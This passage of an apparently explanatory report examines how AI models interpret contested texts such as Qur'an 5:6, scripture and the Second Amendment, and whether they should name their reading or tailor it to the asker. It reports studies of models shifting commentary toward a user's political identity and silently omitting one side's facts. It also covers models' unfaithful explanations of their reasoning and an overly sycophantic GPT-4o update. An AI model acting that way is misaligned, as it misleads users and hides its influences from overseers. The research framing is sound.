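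One pair of prompts asked whether the UK should give military assistance in response to Russia's actions. The first version referred to "the Ukrainian government" and "Russia's unprovoked invasion", and the second to "the Kiev regime" and "Russia's special military operation". The models chose a level of agreement or wrote a short answer, which three judge models scored. Positions ran from 1 to 5, with higher scores for the side the researchers had designated "pro", and the effect was:

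F = average position with pro-side wording − average position with anti-side wording

A model that averaged 4.2 with the first version and 3.3 with the second would have an effect of 0.9. For the open-weight models, contested terms had an average effect of 0.88 points, and changing the terms moved the answer to the opposite side of the issue in 16.9% of pairs. For the three closed models, which included GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, the average effect was about 0.41 points, and the answer changed sides in 4.2% of pairs.

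Some of this may be a reaction to the words rather than a change of position. A model that supports aid to Ukraine might agree less with a statement that calls the war a "special military operation", because agreeing could imply that it accepts the description. This problem should be smaller when the model writes its own answer. The effect was smaller in that case but still considerable, at about 0.66 points for open-weight models compared with 1.10 in multiple choice.

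Built-in assumptions had a larger average effect, 1.22 points for open-weight models and about 0.94 for closed ones, but this effect is harder to interpret because a model could agree with both opposing statements. For example, one statement was that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits, and its counterpart was that immigration lowers wages and takes Americans' jobs. If a model rated both 4, the second rating would become a 2 when the researchers reversed its scale, creating a two-point effect without any change in the model's views. Agreement with both sides accounted for 38% of the open-weight models' multiple-choice effect.

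In the written version, the models had to answer questions such as "How does immigration depress wages and take jobs from American workers?" Anyone who answers without challenging the premise will sound opposed to immigration. Similarly, "Why does Paul tell slaves to remain slaves in 1 Corinthians 7:21?" assumes one side of a dispute about what the verse means. A model that answers without questioning this assumption confirms that reading, even if it would have given a different one by default.

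An experiment with recipes comes closer to testing interpretation. In *We're Cooked!*, Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (2026) asked eight models to translate a recipe into the language of an unnamed "aggressor", "enemy", "coloniser" or "neighbour". The models had to work out which language was meant, or ask. All eight tended to choose Russian when the request was in Ukrainian and Arabic when it was in Hebrew. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked for clarification most often.

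The loaded words changed how often the models translated and which languages they chose. But even for "neighbour", Russian was usually the most common choice other than English, so the words only partly explain the choices. The experiment shows how models resolve an ambiguous instruction, and it is weak evidence about whether they would slant the translation of a contested text.

### What the asker reveals

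Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also added short user biographies to otherwise identical survey questions. The open-weight models' average positions differed by 0.83 to 1.48 points on the five-point scale between liberal and conservative users, compared with 0.61 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna. The user's race, gender, age and education had little effect.

A stated identity differs from a stated opinion, since a conservative may hold a liberal view on a particular issue. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They wrote 450 short news items, each with evidence for both the left and the right, and had 13 models comment on each. Some prompts described the user as one of nine political types, such as "Committed Conservatives". Others gave only a first-person argument for one side, and some included both.

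Three judge models scored the commentary from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right). The table shows the gap between a model's rightward and leftward shifts for each kind of information.

| Model | Effect of identity | Effect of opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

All 13 models shifted towards the position they associated with the user's identity. Most also shifted towards an opinion the user stated, but Kimi shifted away from it. The models that responded most to identity tended to respond least to opinion, with a rank correlation of −0.76. A test that used only stated opinions would therefore miss Kimi's main weakness, its sensitivity to the user's identity.

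The combined effect was smaller than the sum of the two separate effects. When models had both kinds of information, the average shift was 3.8 to 7.1 points, depending on the model, while the separate shifts added up to between 6.6 and 10.5. When the user's identity and argument conflicted, models sometimes followed the identity. For example, when a "Committed Conservative" made a left-wing argument, Kimi's commentary moved 6.9 points to the right.

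These shifts are mainly in opinion, because the prompt asked for an opinion on the news. But each model was also given a text, so the judges could check what its commentary left out. They found that 9% of the commentaries omitted one side's facts or arguments when the user revealed nothing. This rose to 20% when the user revealed an identity, 28% when they revealed an opinion and 39% when they revealed both. A user who saw only the commentary might not notice the omission. The prompt also told models not to mention the user's social category, so they could not easily explain that they had adapted the answer.

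A user's background can also affect how models interpret ordinary words. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) tested expressions such as "evening", which may or may not include 6 pm. The more cultural clues the prompts contained, the more the models' interpretations differed between cultures. This result concerns meaning rather than opinion. So does SectEval's finding that the user's country affected whether models gave Sunni or Shia answers, at least where the answer depended on a text.

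### Contested documents

Results about opinions are only a rough guide to readings. They show that a model has learned several positions on an issue and that a small clue can determine which one it gives. The same could happen with readings, since the models in the 1 Corinthians experiment could produce a second reading when challenged.

A text limits how a model can plausibly interpret it. A summary of the Treaty of Trianon, which fixed Hungary's borders in 1920, has to give the same borders in Hungarian and Romanian, but an answer about whether the treaty was unjust could differ between the two languages. Opinion tests therefore probably exaggerate how much a model's reading of a clear passage would change, and are more informative about passages that leave room for disagreement. They are also a poor guide to the direction of the change. For example, a model that treated every liberal as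 preferring the militia reading of the Second Amendment would be wrong about the liberal legal scholar Sanford Levinson.

The most direct way to test the effect of language is to give a model the same document and change only the language of the request. Smirnov (2026) did this in *The Language You Ask In*, using Russian and Ukrainian prompts about a contested document from Ukrainian civil society. According to Gorovaia and colleagues, the framing supported the document's legitimacy in one language and undermined it in the other. However, the test used only one document, from a country at war.

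Gorovaia and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yulia Levit and colleagues in which models translated controversial texts between Hebrew and English. Translations into English leaned left and those into Hebrew leaned right, though not consistently across models.

### Novels and stories

There is little evidence on literature, and the best experiment uses plot summaries. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) took Wikipedia summaries of 14 novels from 14 countries and translated each into 14 languages. They collected 588 morals from human readers and compared them with morals from seven models. Readers can reasonably disagree about a story's moral. One reader of Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper may learn that hard work is rewarded, and another that those with plenty should share.

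The morals that GPT-4o and Gemini gave for stories were similar to people's, and human evaluators liked them. But the models' morals varied much less between languages and expressed a narrower set of values, even though the prompts told the models to answer as native speakers from the relevant country. For a Korean novel, GPT-4o's morals in Hungarian and Japanese were both about self-sacrifice, while a German reader's moral was "Fate takes strange paths."

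Culture explained little of the variation among the human readers, however. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, morals written by people who read in different languages had an average similarity of 0.42. Sharing a language raised this by only 0.011, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Most of the variety a user loses may therefore come from individual readers rather than national traditions. The researchers discarded about 12% of the human morals because they resembled AI output. This could exaggerate the gap between humans and AI, although restoring them did not change the main results.

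Models may vary too little between languages when they interpret stories, but a great deal when they describe disputed history. This may be because national disputes lead people to write conflicting accounts in each language, while few people anywhere write about the moral of a little-known foreign novel.

*The LALA Benchmark* (2026) tests literary and linguistic analysis, partly with deliberately altered passages. Models often missed changes to a well-known passage and gave its familiar interpretation, or gave only one reading where the wording allowed another.

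Most cultural benchmarks would not detect this. *From annotation to reasoning* (Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen, 2026) points out that these benchmarks usually test factual knowledge, agreement with surveys or recognition of a meaning chosen in advance. The paper proposes testing, first on Danish literature, whether a model can support a reading with evidence from the text and revise it after criticism. Literary scholars could then give high marks to a well-supported reading even if they disagreed with it.

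## Whether a model should name its reading or fit it to the asker

A model that explains a contested text can tell the user which reading it follows or leave that out. It can also give everyone the same reading or choose one to suit the person asking. These decisions are separate, so a model could adapt its reading to the user and say so, or give every user the same reading and never mention that others exist.

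### Five answers about one verse

Verse 5:6 of the Qur'an tells believers preparing for prayer to wash their faces and their hands up to the elbows and to wipe their heads, "and your feet to the ankles". The last phrase has no verb of its own, and Muslims have handed down two ways of reciting "your feet" that differ by one vowel. *Arjulakum* makes the feet another object of "wash", while *arjulikum* most naturally groups them with the heads, which believers wipe. Sunni jurists require washing the feet, and Shia jurists require wiping them. Both sides also rely on reports of what Muhammad did, and each has an explanation for the other's vowel. English readers may never notice the problem, because translators such as Marmaduke Pickthall insert "(wash)" before "your feet".

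Suppose someone asks a model what they should do with their feet before prayer, according to this verse. The table shows five ways to answer, the last for a user who has already mentioned being Shia.

| Kind of answer | Sample |
|---|---|
| One reading, unmarked | "Wash them up to the ankles." |
| One reading, with its tradition named | "According to Sunni jurists, wash them up to the ankles." |
| Several labelled readings | "Sunni jurists take the verse to require washing your feet, and Shia jurists take it to require wiping them with damp hands. The Arabic word for 'feet' can go with either verb." |
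| A question back | "Sunni and Shia Muslims read this verse differently. Do you follow either tradition, or would you like to compare them?" |
| The reading of the user's own tradition | "Wipe them with damp hands." |

The unmarked answer and the tailored one look alike because both are plain instructions with no sign that anyone disagrees. The tailored answer is more useful to a Shia Muslim about to pray. But it is wrong for a Shia student writing an essay on Sunni law, who may not notice the error because the answer matches what they learned at home.

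Asking the user works well when the readings lead to different actions and the user knows which reading they want, but someone who converted last week may not know. The sample question at least mentions the two traditions, which "What kind of answer would you like?" would not. When a program sends a model thousands of documents to summarise, no one is there to reply, so the developer has to choose the frame in advance.

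### The case for naming the reading

Readers can dispute a choice of reading only if they know there was one. Razeghi calls it "interpretive misplacement" when people treat a model's fluent answer as the settled meaning of a text, even though the answer came with no stated frame, no rival readings and no way to find the supporting passages. A frame consists of an answer's sources, scope and assumed values. An answer about the verse might state that it relies on the Qur'an and the Sunni hadith collections, covers ritual law rather than the history of the text, and follows the four Sunni schools. A Shia reader could then object to the choice of hadith, which is more useful than objecting only that the answer is wrong.

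Razeghi also proposes "contrastive outputs", in which the model prints rival readings in parallel, each with a label. Developers can do this now with ordinary prompts and search tools. They can also set the frame in advance with a header that limits the model to certain sources or one jurisdiction. Razeghi calls such a boundary an "artificial horizon", after Gadamer's word for the range of what a person can see from their place in history. If users can read the header, they can see what the developer chose. If the header is hidden, the organisation that wrote it may present the model's output as neutral expertise when the organisation's own choice of sources produced the result, which Razeghi calls "authority laundering".

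Disclosure is supposed to let users challenge an answer. Under Razeghi's principle of "contestability by design", a user who objects should get either a revised answer or a statement of what evidence would change it. For instance, if a user objects to "wash", the model could reply that it would change its answer if the user followed Shia law, but that the vowel alone would not change it because Sunni jurists know both recitations.

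For decisions that are hard to reverse, Razeghi describes a five-step procedure, the Hermeneutic Safety Loop. If an education ministry wanted a model's help writing a textbook lesson on prayer for Sunni and Shia pupils, officials and the model would first set out several readings of the verse. They would record the assumptions and values behind each one, such as which hadith collections it relies on. The model would then compare the readings and cite evidence for each, without ranking them where the preference depends on disputed values. The officials would choose what to print and record the remaining disagreement, who approved the choice and, where appropriate, when the ministry would reconsider it.

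That much work is reasonable for a national textbook but far too much for one person's question. Razeghi's argument is also conceptual and includes no experiment on whether people who see frames and labels contest more answers.

In a classroom, even a well-labelled reading may leave students too little to interpret. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a Khan Academy tutoring chatbot that explained the green light in *The Great Gatsby* as "my yearning for the past and my hope to reunite with Daisy". They object that the light is an open symbol, and that students learn by working out for themselves what it might mean. The chatbot was evidently speaking as Gatsby, so its answer was labelled in a way, and it is a fair account of what the light means to him. But a student who wanted to know what the light means in the novel could easily take it as the whole answer. The chatbot would have taught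 more by asking a question back, such as what else in the book is green.

### Length and false balance

The most common complaint about disclosure is that it makes answers long. This is a serious objection to surveying every view, but a very weak one to naming the tradition, which adds four words to the sample answer above. The labelled list has 32 words where the unmarked answer has six, and a proper account of the grammar and the hadith would take pages.

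Naming the reading behind each interpretation is harder with longer texts. If a chapter has ten disputed passages with two readings each, there are 1,024 possible combinations. A summary cannot list them all, and a note on every passage would make the summary hard to follow. One general statement, such as "this summary follows Sunni commentaries", is more practical, with a separate note only where the choice of reading changes what the reader would do or believe.

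More explanation can also make an answer harder to challenge. Razeghi warns of "false transparency", in which a system produces long rationales or dashboards that look open but do not let users trace the evidence or question the assumptions. A page of disclaimers before every answer would be an example, and most people would soon skip it.

False balance is a harder problem. Two labelled readings side by side look equal even when they are not. The number of people who hold a reading is also separate from the strength of the evidence for it. The Sunni majority is relevant to a question about what most Muslims do, but not to one about the grammar of the verse. A model can state both, for example by writing that most Muslims wash their feet and that the wording alone does not decide the matter.

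Razeghi limits the list to "defensible" readings and would withhold a ranking only where the preference depends on contested values. This implies that a model should rank readings when the evidence favours one, which seems right. Someone must still decide which readings are defensible, and interpretive traditions have their own ways of doing this. Ahmad (2026) explains in *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* that classical Islamic legal theory separates definitive evidence (*qat'i*) from presumptive evidence (*zanni*), and that scholars often add caveats about uncertainty or minority views. A chatbot can present an invented ruling, a poorly attested hadith and a well-established minority position in the same confident tone. Using the tradition's own grades of evidence would inform the reader better than a bare list or a single verdict.

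### Wrong labels and unreliable explanations

Naming the tradition behind a reading adds a claim that can be false. In the test by Atif and colleagues, fewer than half of GPT-4o's English answers about Maliki law were fully correct. Adding "according to the Maliki school" to the wrong answers would only make them more persuasive. An answer can also fit the reputation of the tradition it names without following its method. This may have happened when GPT-4 and Claude gave "originalist" answers that matched the votes of conservative justices.

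But a false label is easier to catch than a false answer with no label, such as "this is required", because the label tells readers where to check. If a model says "the Maliki school requires this", they can consult a Maliki manual. A reference to a named jurist or commentary is better still. Ahmad recommends that chatbots cite sources users can check and make it obvious when they have none. Ahmad also warns of "sectarian drift", in which a chatbot blends rulings from different traditions without disclosing it. No single label would be correct for such an answer, so a developer who required labels would at least discover the blending.

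A further objection is that models cannot reliably report what shaped their answers. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the correct option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, but their step-by-step explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to prompts for models trained to reason before answering. When the hints changed the answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them in its written reasoning about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Those models are old now, but there is no obvious reason why a model should have full access to the causes of its output.

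This objection is decisive only against disclosures about why a model chose a reading. "I chose the Sunni reading because most of my sources are Sunni" is a claim about what happened inside the model, and users have little reason to trust it. "This is the Sunni reading" is a claim about Sunni law, so a scholar can check it without access to the model, and it can be true even if the cause of the model's answer is unknown. Developers should therefore ask models to identify readings rather than explain why they chose them. Where the cause matters, a log of the searches and instructions behind an answer is better evidence than the model's account. Users learned from Grok 4's log, for example, that it had looked up Elon Musk's posts.

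### Does a label change what readers believe?

The case for disclosure depends on readers noticing it. Some of the closest evidence is about labels that identify who wrote or paid for a message, rather than the interpretive tradition behind it.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. They told some people that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages moved opinions by almost ten percentage points on average. Nearly everyone believed the label they saw, but the labels did not significantly change how far opinions moved.

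*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, found that disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire. People guessed the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guesses were too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The guessers discounted the advice, but not by enough, and their guesses were less accurate than when nothing was disclosed.

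Neither result applies directly to AI models, because a model has no commission to earn and "an AI wrote this" gives a reader no reason to think the argument is one-sided. But the coin experiment suggests why a label alone may achieve little. The guessers knew that the advice leaned high but not by how much, so they could not correct for it. A reader who sees "according to Sunni jurists" is in a similar position unless they already know what Shia jurists hold, which the labelled list includes.

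In a simple, direct test, researchers could randomly give readers the unmarked, named or labelled answer about the verse, then ask them a week later what the verse requires, how sure they are and whether other Muslims read it differently. If the first two groups gave the same replies, naming the tradition would serve little purpose beyond courtesy.

### Three kinds of pluralism

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) distinguishes and defines three aims of researchers who want models to reflect human disagreement. The survey is about preferences and opinions, but the definitions also apply to readings of texts.

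Overton pluralism means representing the range of views that people support. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of positions the public will accept at a given time. A single answer about the verse on feet does this if it includes both washing and wiping.

Steerable pluralism means following a named perspective faithfully. For example, a steerable model gives the correct Shia rule when someone asks for it. Changing the answer is not enough, because the new answer may be a stereotype of the tradition.

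Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a particular group of people would:

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

Here x is the question, y is an answer and g is the group. P_M is the probability that the model gives the answer, and P_H is the share of the group that gives it.

Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating a survey but a poor way to answer individuals. Suppose that 85% of the people asking about the verse are Sunni and 15% are Shia, and that a model says "wash" in 85% of its answers and "wipe" in the rest, without knowing who is asking. The share of people who receive their own tradition's reading is:

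0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745

About a quarter of users would get the other tradition's rule without being told whose it was. A model that always answered "wash" would misdirect fewer users, 15%, but that would include every Shia user. The labelled list includes every user's reading.

Matching the total can hide worse errors. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swapped the two percentages would still match the overall figure of 50% exactly. Similarly, a model could give Sunni rulings to Shia users and Shia rulings to Sunni users and still look balanced in its totals.

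Each kind of pluralism also needs a reference group, which can be a whole population, a country or a smaller community. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 papers that specified both the kind of pluralism and the group. Some papers addressed several combinations, so there were 38 cases in all, of which 18 concerned distributional pluralism, 16 steerable pluralism and only four Overton pluralism. All four Overton cases were for a whole population. Under their search rules, Wu and Bodhwani found no work that checked whether a model covered the range of views within a country or a subgroup. This is a serious gap for scripture, because a list that covers "Islam" may include only one of several views that Shia scholars hold.

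Wu and Bodhwani treat personalisation (fitting an answer to one individual) as a related problem rather than a fourth kind of pluralism. A model can predict perfectly which reading each user would like without ever showing anyone that people disagree.

### Fitting the reading to the asker

The best argument for tailoring is that many people ask from inside a tradition. A Shia Muslim who asks how to wash before prayer usually wants to pray correctly, which for them means following Shia law. An answer that lists the Sunni rule first, or presents both as options, treats a settled duty as a personal preference. According to The Christian Post, OpenAI's researchers reported that people ask ChatGPT to "help them understand how their traditions approach particular questions", which means these users have already chosen the tradition they want the answer to follow.

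The argument for fitting the reading to the asker is much weaker when the model guesses the asker's tradition. In SectEval, adding a sentence that named the user's country changed most of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers from one branch of Islam to the other. If 90% of a country follows one branch, a guess based on nationality is wrong for one user in ten. Those users all belong to the minority, and schools and officials may already assume they belong to the majority. A guess can also reveal something the user would rather keep private, for example to relatives who share the computer.

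Even a correct guess about the user may do harm by repeating what the user already believes. Ahmad worries that chatbots tuned for engagement will show people views like the ones they have responded to before, but did not measure whether this happens. Ahmad contrasts such chatbots with an Islamic education that involves long study of scholarly disagreement. In that tradition, differences between jurists (*ikhtilaf*) are an expected result of careful interpretation, so a student who meets only one view has missed part of the subject.

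Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that if models explain the same term differently to different groups, people will think they agree, or disagree, when they do not. For example, a Sunni student and a Shia student planning a university prayer room might agree that it needs somewhere to "wash as the Qur'an requires". Each asks an assistant that knows their background what this involves. The Sunni student then pictures a low basin for feet and the Shia student an ordinary sink, and they may not discover the difference until the plumbing is being installed. An answer to either student that said whose reading it gave would have prevented this.

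The opposite risk is that a model settles the meaning of a phrase whose vagueness was helping people cooperate. If the two students had agreed only on "suitable washing facilities", an architect could have met both students' needs without anyone raising the theology.

Most of these objections apply to tailoring that is hidden or based on a guess. They have much less force when the user picks the tradition and the answer names it, as in "In Shia law, which you said you follow, wipe them with damp hands". The user can then correct a wrong assumption and see that other readings exist. This approach does not fully solve the problem of reinforcing beliefs, since people can choose to hear only their own side, but they have always been able to do that with books.

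### Chatbots that declare a tradition

Some Islamic chatbots already differ openly by tradition. Ahmad compares more than a dozen and sorts them by who runs them, what they cover, how much authority they claim, how they find their answers and which branch or movement of Islam they follow. WisQu is openly based on Shia thought and draws on the Qur'an, hadith and Shia law. Most of the others are based on Sunni thought.

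A person who opens WisQu has chosen a Shia source, much as one chooses a mosque. A chatbot with a general name is less open if it answers from Sunni sources without saying so, and users of several products would struggle to find out which sources the answers come from. Ahmad lists no source information for IslamicGPT or Maarifa AI and "minimal disclosure" for SheikhGPT, which issues rulings in the persona of a scholar. Ansari Chat offers several scholarly views, and its developers have published its code.

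Ahmad thinks that declaring a tradition can increase a community's trust but may also deepen divisions, particularly if companies build products for separate sectarian markets. Both effects are plausible, but Ahmad surveyed products, not users, and so has no data for weighing one against the other. A more certain benefit is that critics get a standard for judging the answers. A Shia scholar can test whether WisQu gets Shia law right, but can't test a chatbot this way if it is presented as speaking for Islam in general.

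A sect is also a fairly coarse label. Many Twelver Shia, the largest Shia branch, follow the rulings of a particular senior jurist, and these jurists differ on points of practice. A Shia chatbot that gives one ruling as "the Shia position" repeats the original problem on a smaller scale. Gur-Arieh and colleagues similarly argue that "fatwa engines" and "digital rabbis" may reduce a varied tradition to one voice even for its own members. Ahmad recommends that chatbots label the legal tradition behind an answer and, where authorities differ, show the difference instead of blending their views.

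Some institutions hand difficult cases to people. Ahmad describes robots in the Grand Mosque in Mecca that guide pilgrims in several languages and can connect them by video to a human scholar. The scholar can ask which school the pilgrim follows and take responsibility for the ruling.

### What believers want

The best-known survey on the subject asked American Christians how AI should handle scripture passages that interpreters disagree about. *How AI Is Shaping Bible Interpretation* reports the results. Barna, a research firm, surveyed 1,514 US adults and 442 Protestant pastors in late 2025, working with Gloo, a company that sells technology to churches. The table combines these results with the fuller figures in Mbah's article *Most pastors wary of AI misinterpreting Scripture, polling finds*.

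| What AI should do where interpretations differ | Pastors | Practising Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Explain all the major interpretations without choosing | 60% | 26% |
| Say which interpretation is best or correct | 10% | 26% |
| Give only the most widely accepted interpretation | 5% | 20% |
| Not interpret the passage | 9% | 19% |

In two rows combined, 46% of practising Christians want a single interpretation, compared with 15% of pastors. Only about a quarter of practising Christians want the neutral survey of interpretations that most pastors prefer. Yet 83% of practising Christians worry about AI misinterpreting scripture, as do 94% of pastors and 74% of all US adults.

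Barna also asked how AI should handle its own uncertainty about such a passage, and the groups were closer. Both pastors (42%) and practising Christians (32%) most often chose showing several interpretations side by side. Pastors' second choice was citing the scholarly disagreement and its sources (32%), while practising Christians' was a caveat or disclaimer (21%). Barna's vice president of research, Daniel Copeland, pointed out that people can follow a citation to the scholarship, whereas they learn from a caveat only that a disagreement exists.

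Fewer pastors supported showing several interpretations in the second question than in the first (42% against 60%), but more practising Christians did (32% against 26%). The options were different, so some pastors who wanted a comparison in the first question may have chosen the citation of scholarly disagreement in the second. A company designing a product should not rely on either question alone.

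The 34-point gap between pastors and congregations is too large to be due to chance. Barna gives margins of error of 2.0 points for the adults and 2.8 for the pastors. The usual 95% formula gives about 2.5 and 4.7, and the margin for practising Christians must be larger than for all adults because they are only part of that sample, but the gap is still much larger than these margins. The reason for the gap is less clear. Copeland thinks pastors are used to comparing commentaries when they write sermons. They may also prefer that a machine leave the final word to a pastor.

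The options Barna reports don't include the interpretation of the user's own church. A Baptist who wants AI to give the "correct" interpretation of a verse on baptism may well mean the Baptist one, and a Catholic may well mean the Catholic one. The survey therefore shows that many believers want a definite answer, but not whether they want everyone to get the same one. It also leaves out non-Protestant clergy and anyone outside the US.

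These preferences matter more because many people already trust the answers. A separate Barna report, *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026), found that one in three US adults considered AI's spiritual guidance as trustworthy as a pastor's. People can usually learn a pastor's denomination from the sign outside the church, but an AI's answer may not identify the tradition behind its reading.

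### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company wants models to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" and understand people's intentions and values. Faithfulness to human intent is the first of five values. The others are harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

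The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions of the Spec in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. By this account, under the new version, a model should answer an ambiguous question by covering all the possibilities if it can, and ask for clarification as needed. This favours giving a labelled list of readings and asking the user which one they mean. The Spec also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because it would be replacing the person's judgment with its own.

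Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes another new subsection, "consider context carefully", on how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want. Mowshowitz summarises the guidance as using what the model knows about a user without overgeneralising, overriding the details of the request or revealing private information. The model should also work this knowledge in silently or naturally where possible.

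When a model recommends dinner, it is polite not to mention that it used a memory about the user. With the verse about feet, the same silence could mean telling a user who once mentioned being Shia to wipe their feet, without disclosing that the model chose this reading because of that memory. A model that valued transparency more highly would disclose it. The published accounts of the Spec do not settle whether discretion or transparency should take priority when the context determines the meaning of a text. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. Readings of scripture would be good difficult cases to include.

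The 2025 version of the Spec had a section headed "Assume an objective point of view". TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes its aim of "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources without imposing an editorial stance". That sounds like Overton pluralism, but interpretive traditions disagree about which viewpoints are significant and which sources are reliable. Sunni and Shia scholars, for example, disagree about which of Muhammad's companions were reliable.

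OpenAI also lets developers direct their own applications within its limits, so a company could presumably build a Shia or Baptist assistant on OpenAI's models and tell users which tradition it follows. OpenAI would still be responsible for the default reading in ChatGPT.

The company states that AI should not become "an arbiter of religious truth" and assigns that role to "individuals, religious leaders, and congregations". This rules out a model that declares one religion true, but it gives no guidance for when the three disagree, as when a church member asks about a verse because they doubt their pastor's explanation. The model would side with the pastor if it gave the church's reading, and with the member if it gave only a rival one.

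A model may also not follow its developer's rules. OpenAI acknowledged that its models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec and that it is still exploring ways to train them, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese report. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' published rules, cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, although the Spec prohibited this. If a model switched to the reading of the user's own tradition without saying so, this would be harder to notice than flattery.

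### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. The company asks Claude to offer balanced information on genuinely contested questions, use neutral rather than loaded terms, and generally keep its own opinions on divisive issues to itself. Anthropic says this does not excuse false balance, and that Claude should speak plainly where the evidence is clear.

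The constitution also says Claude can explain what a religious teaching means to those who believe it without endorsing it, provided the context makes clear which framework the answer assumes. This reasonably justifies some answers that don't name their reading. A person who asks what the Eucharist means to Catholics doesn't need a reminder that Baptists disagree. But context often makes only part of the framework clear. A question about verse 5:6 is obviously about Islam but doesn't indicate whether to answer from Sunni or Shia law.

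Anthropic chooses an interpretive method for one text, Claude's constitution. Where its meaning is unclear, Claude should adopt the interpretation that makes the document the most coherent version of itself, based on the wording and Anthropic's explanations and broader intentions. This is closer to purposivism than to textualism. Reading the US Constitution this way would be contentious. Anthropic does not propose the method for other people's texts, and it gives Claude no comparable instruction for them.

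Quartz describes a lunch in Washington where conservative thinkers asked the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a related question about whether Claude's ethical code was Christian, Aristotelian or Nietzschean. Amodei wasn't sure. A mixture of traditions may be a reasonable basis for a model's conduct, but it is less helpful for interpreting a disputed verse, because an answer that mixes traditions may be one that no community accepts.

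### The US government's rules

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on the AI systems that federal agencies buy. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* reports that the order demands "ideological neutrality" and "truth seeking". Under the order, models must prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The order applies only to government purchases, but a company may find it easier to train one model for all its customers.

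Requiring "historical accuracy" would not settle which reading of the Second Amendment an agency's chatbot should give, since the majority and the dissent in *Heller* both argued from history. The duty to acknowledge uncertainty might lead the chatbot to mention the dispute, but a developer could reply that the Supreme Court's decision makes the law certain.

The order bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user prompts for them or can readily see them. A partisan reading therefore seems acceptable if the user requested it or it is clearly labeled. However, vendors can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the specification or evaluation results. A citizen who asks the agency's chatbot a question is unlikely to read any of these, so the disclosure may reach only the procurement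 office.

The word "intentionally" leaves a larger gap in the ban on ideological judgments. The ban does not clearly cover a default reading that a model absorbed from its training text, because nobody intended that reading.

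## How interpretive neutrality can be measured

Interpretive neutrality means treating rival defensible readings of a text fairly, but researchers define fairness in at least five incompatible ways. Each definition implies a different test, so an answer can pass one test and fail another. Most tests measure answers about politics, but researchers could adapt them to scripture, law or history.

### Five definitions

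The table applies each definition to verse 5:6 of the Qur'an, which Sunni jurists take to require washing the feet before prayer and Shia jurists take to require wiping them.

| Definition | Test | An answer about the verse passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Taking no side | Ask readers or a judge model whether the answer favours a reading | It does not say which rule is correct |
| Equal treatment | Swap the traditions in the prompt and compare the answers | The model argues for wiping as fully and carefully as for washing |
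| Coverage | Compare the answer with a list of defensible readings | It includes every reading on the list |
| Proportional space | Compare each reading's share of the words with its share of support | Washing gets about 85% of the space, if support means the share of Muslims who are Sunni |
| Acceptance by members | Ask members of each tradition whether the answer describes their reading fairly | Both Sunni and Shia readers say yes |

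Most people probably take neutrality to mean not taking sides, but a model can do that by saying nothing useful. In the Model Slant project, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) asked people which US party a model's answer favoured. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a refusal could show no slant and still satisfy nobody.

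Whether a model gives each interpretation space in proportion to its support depends on how researchers measure support. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) measured how often search results and answers from ChatGPT and Copilot mentioned political entities of each leaning. It compared these shares with media consumption, pre-election polls and the 2020 US election results, which can differ from one another. For a reading of a verse, support could mean the number of believers, jurists or published commentaries that favor it.

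Equal treatment and proportional space conflict whenever support is unequal. Suppose an answer spends 100 words on the two rules about feet. Under equal treatment, each rule would get 50 words, while under proportional space, washing would get 85 and wiping 15. Fifteen words are too few to explain the grammar and the hadith behind the Shia rule, so Shia readers might reject the proportional answer as unfair. Proportional space suits a question about what most Muslims do, and equal space suits one about what the verse means.

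### Coverage, validity and evenness

Wu and Bodhwani define two quantities for judging whether an answer includes the right views. Applied to readings, they are:

Coverage = held readings that appear in the answer / all held readings

Validity = held readings that appear in the answer / all readings in the answer

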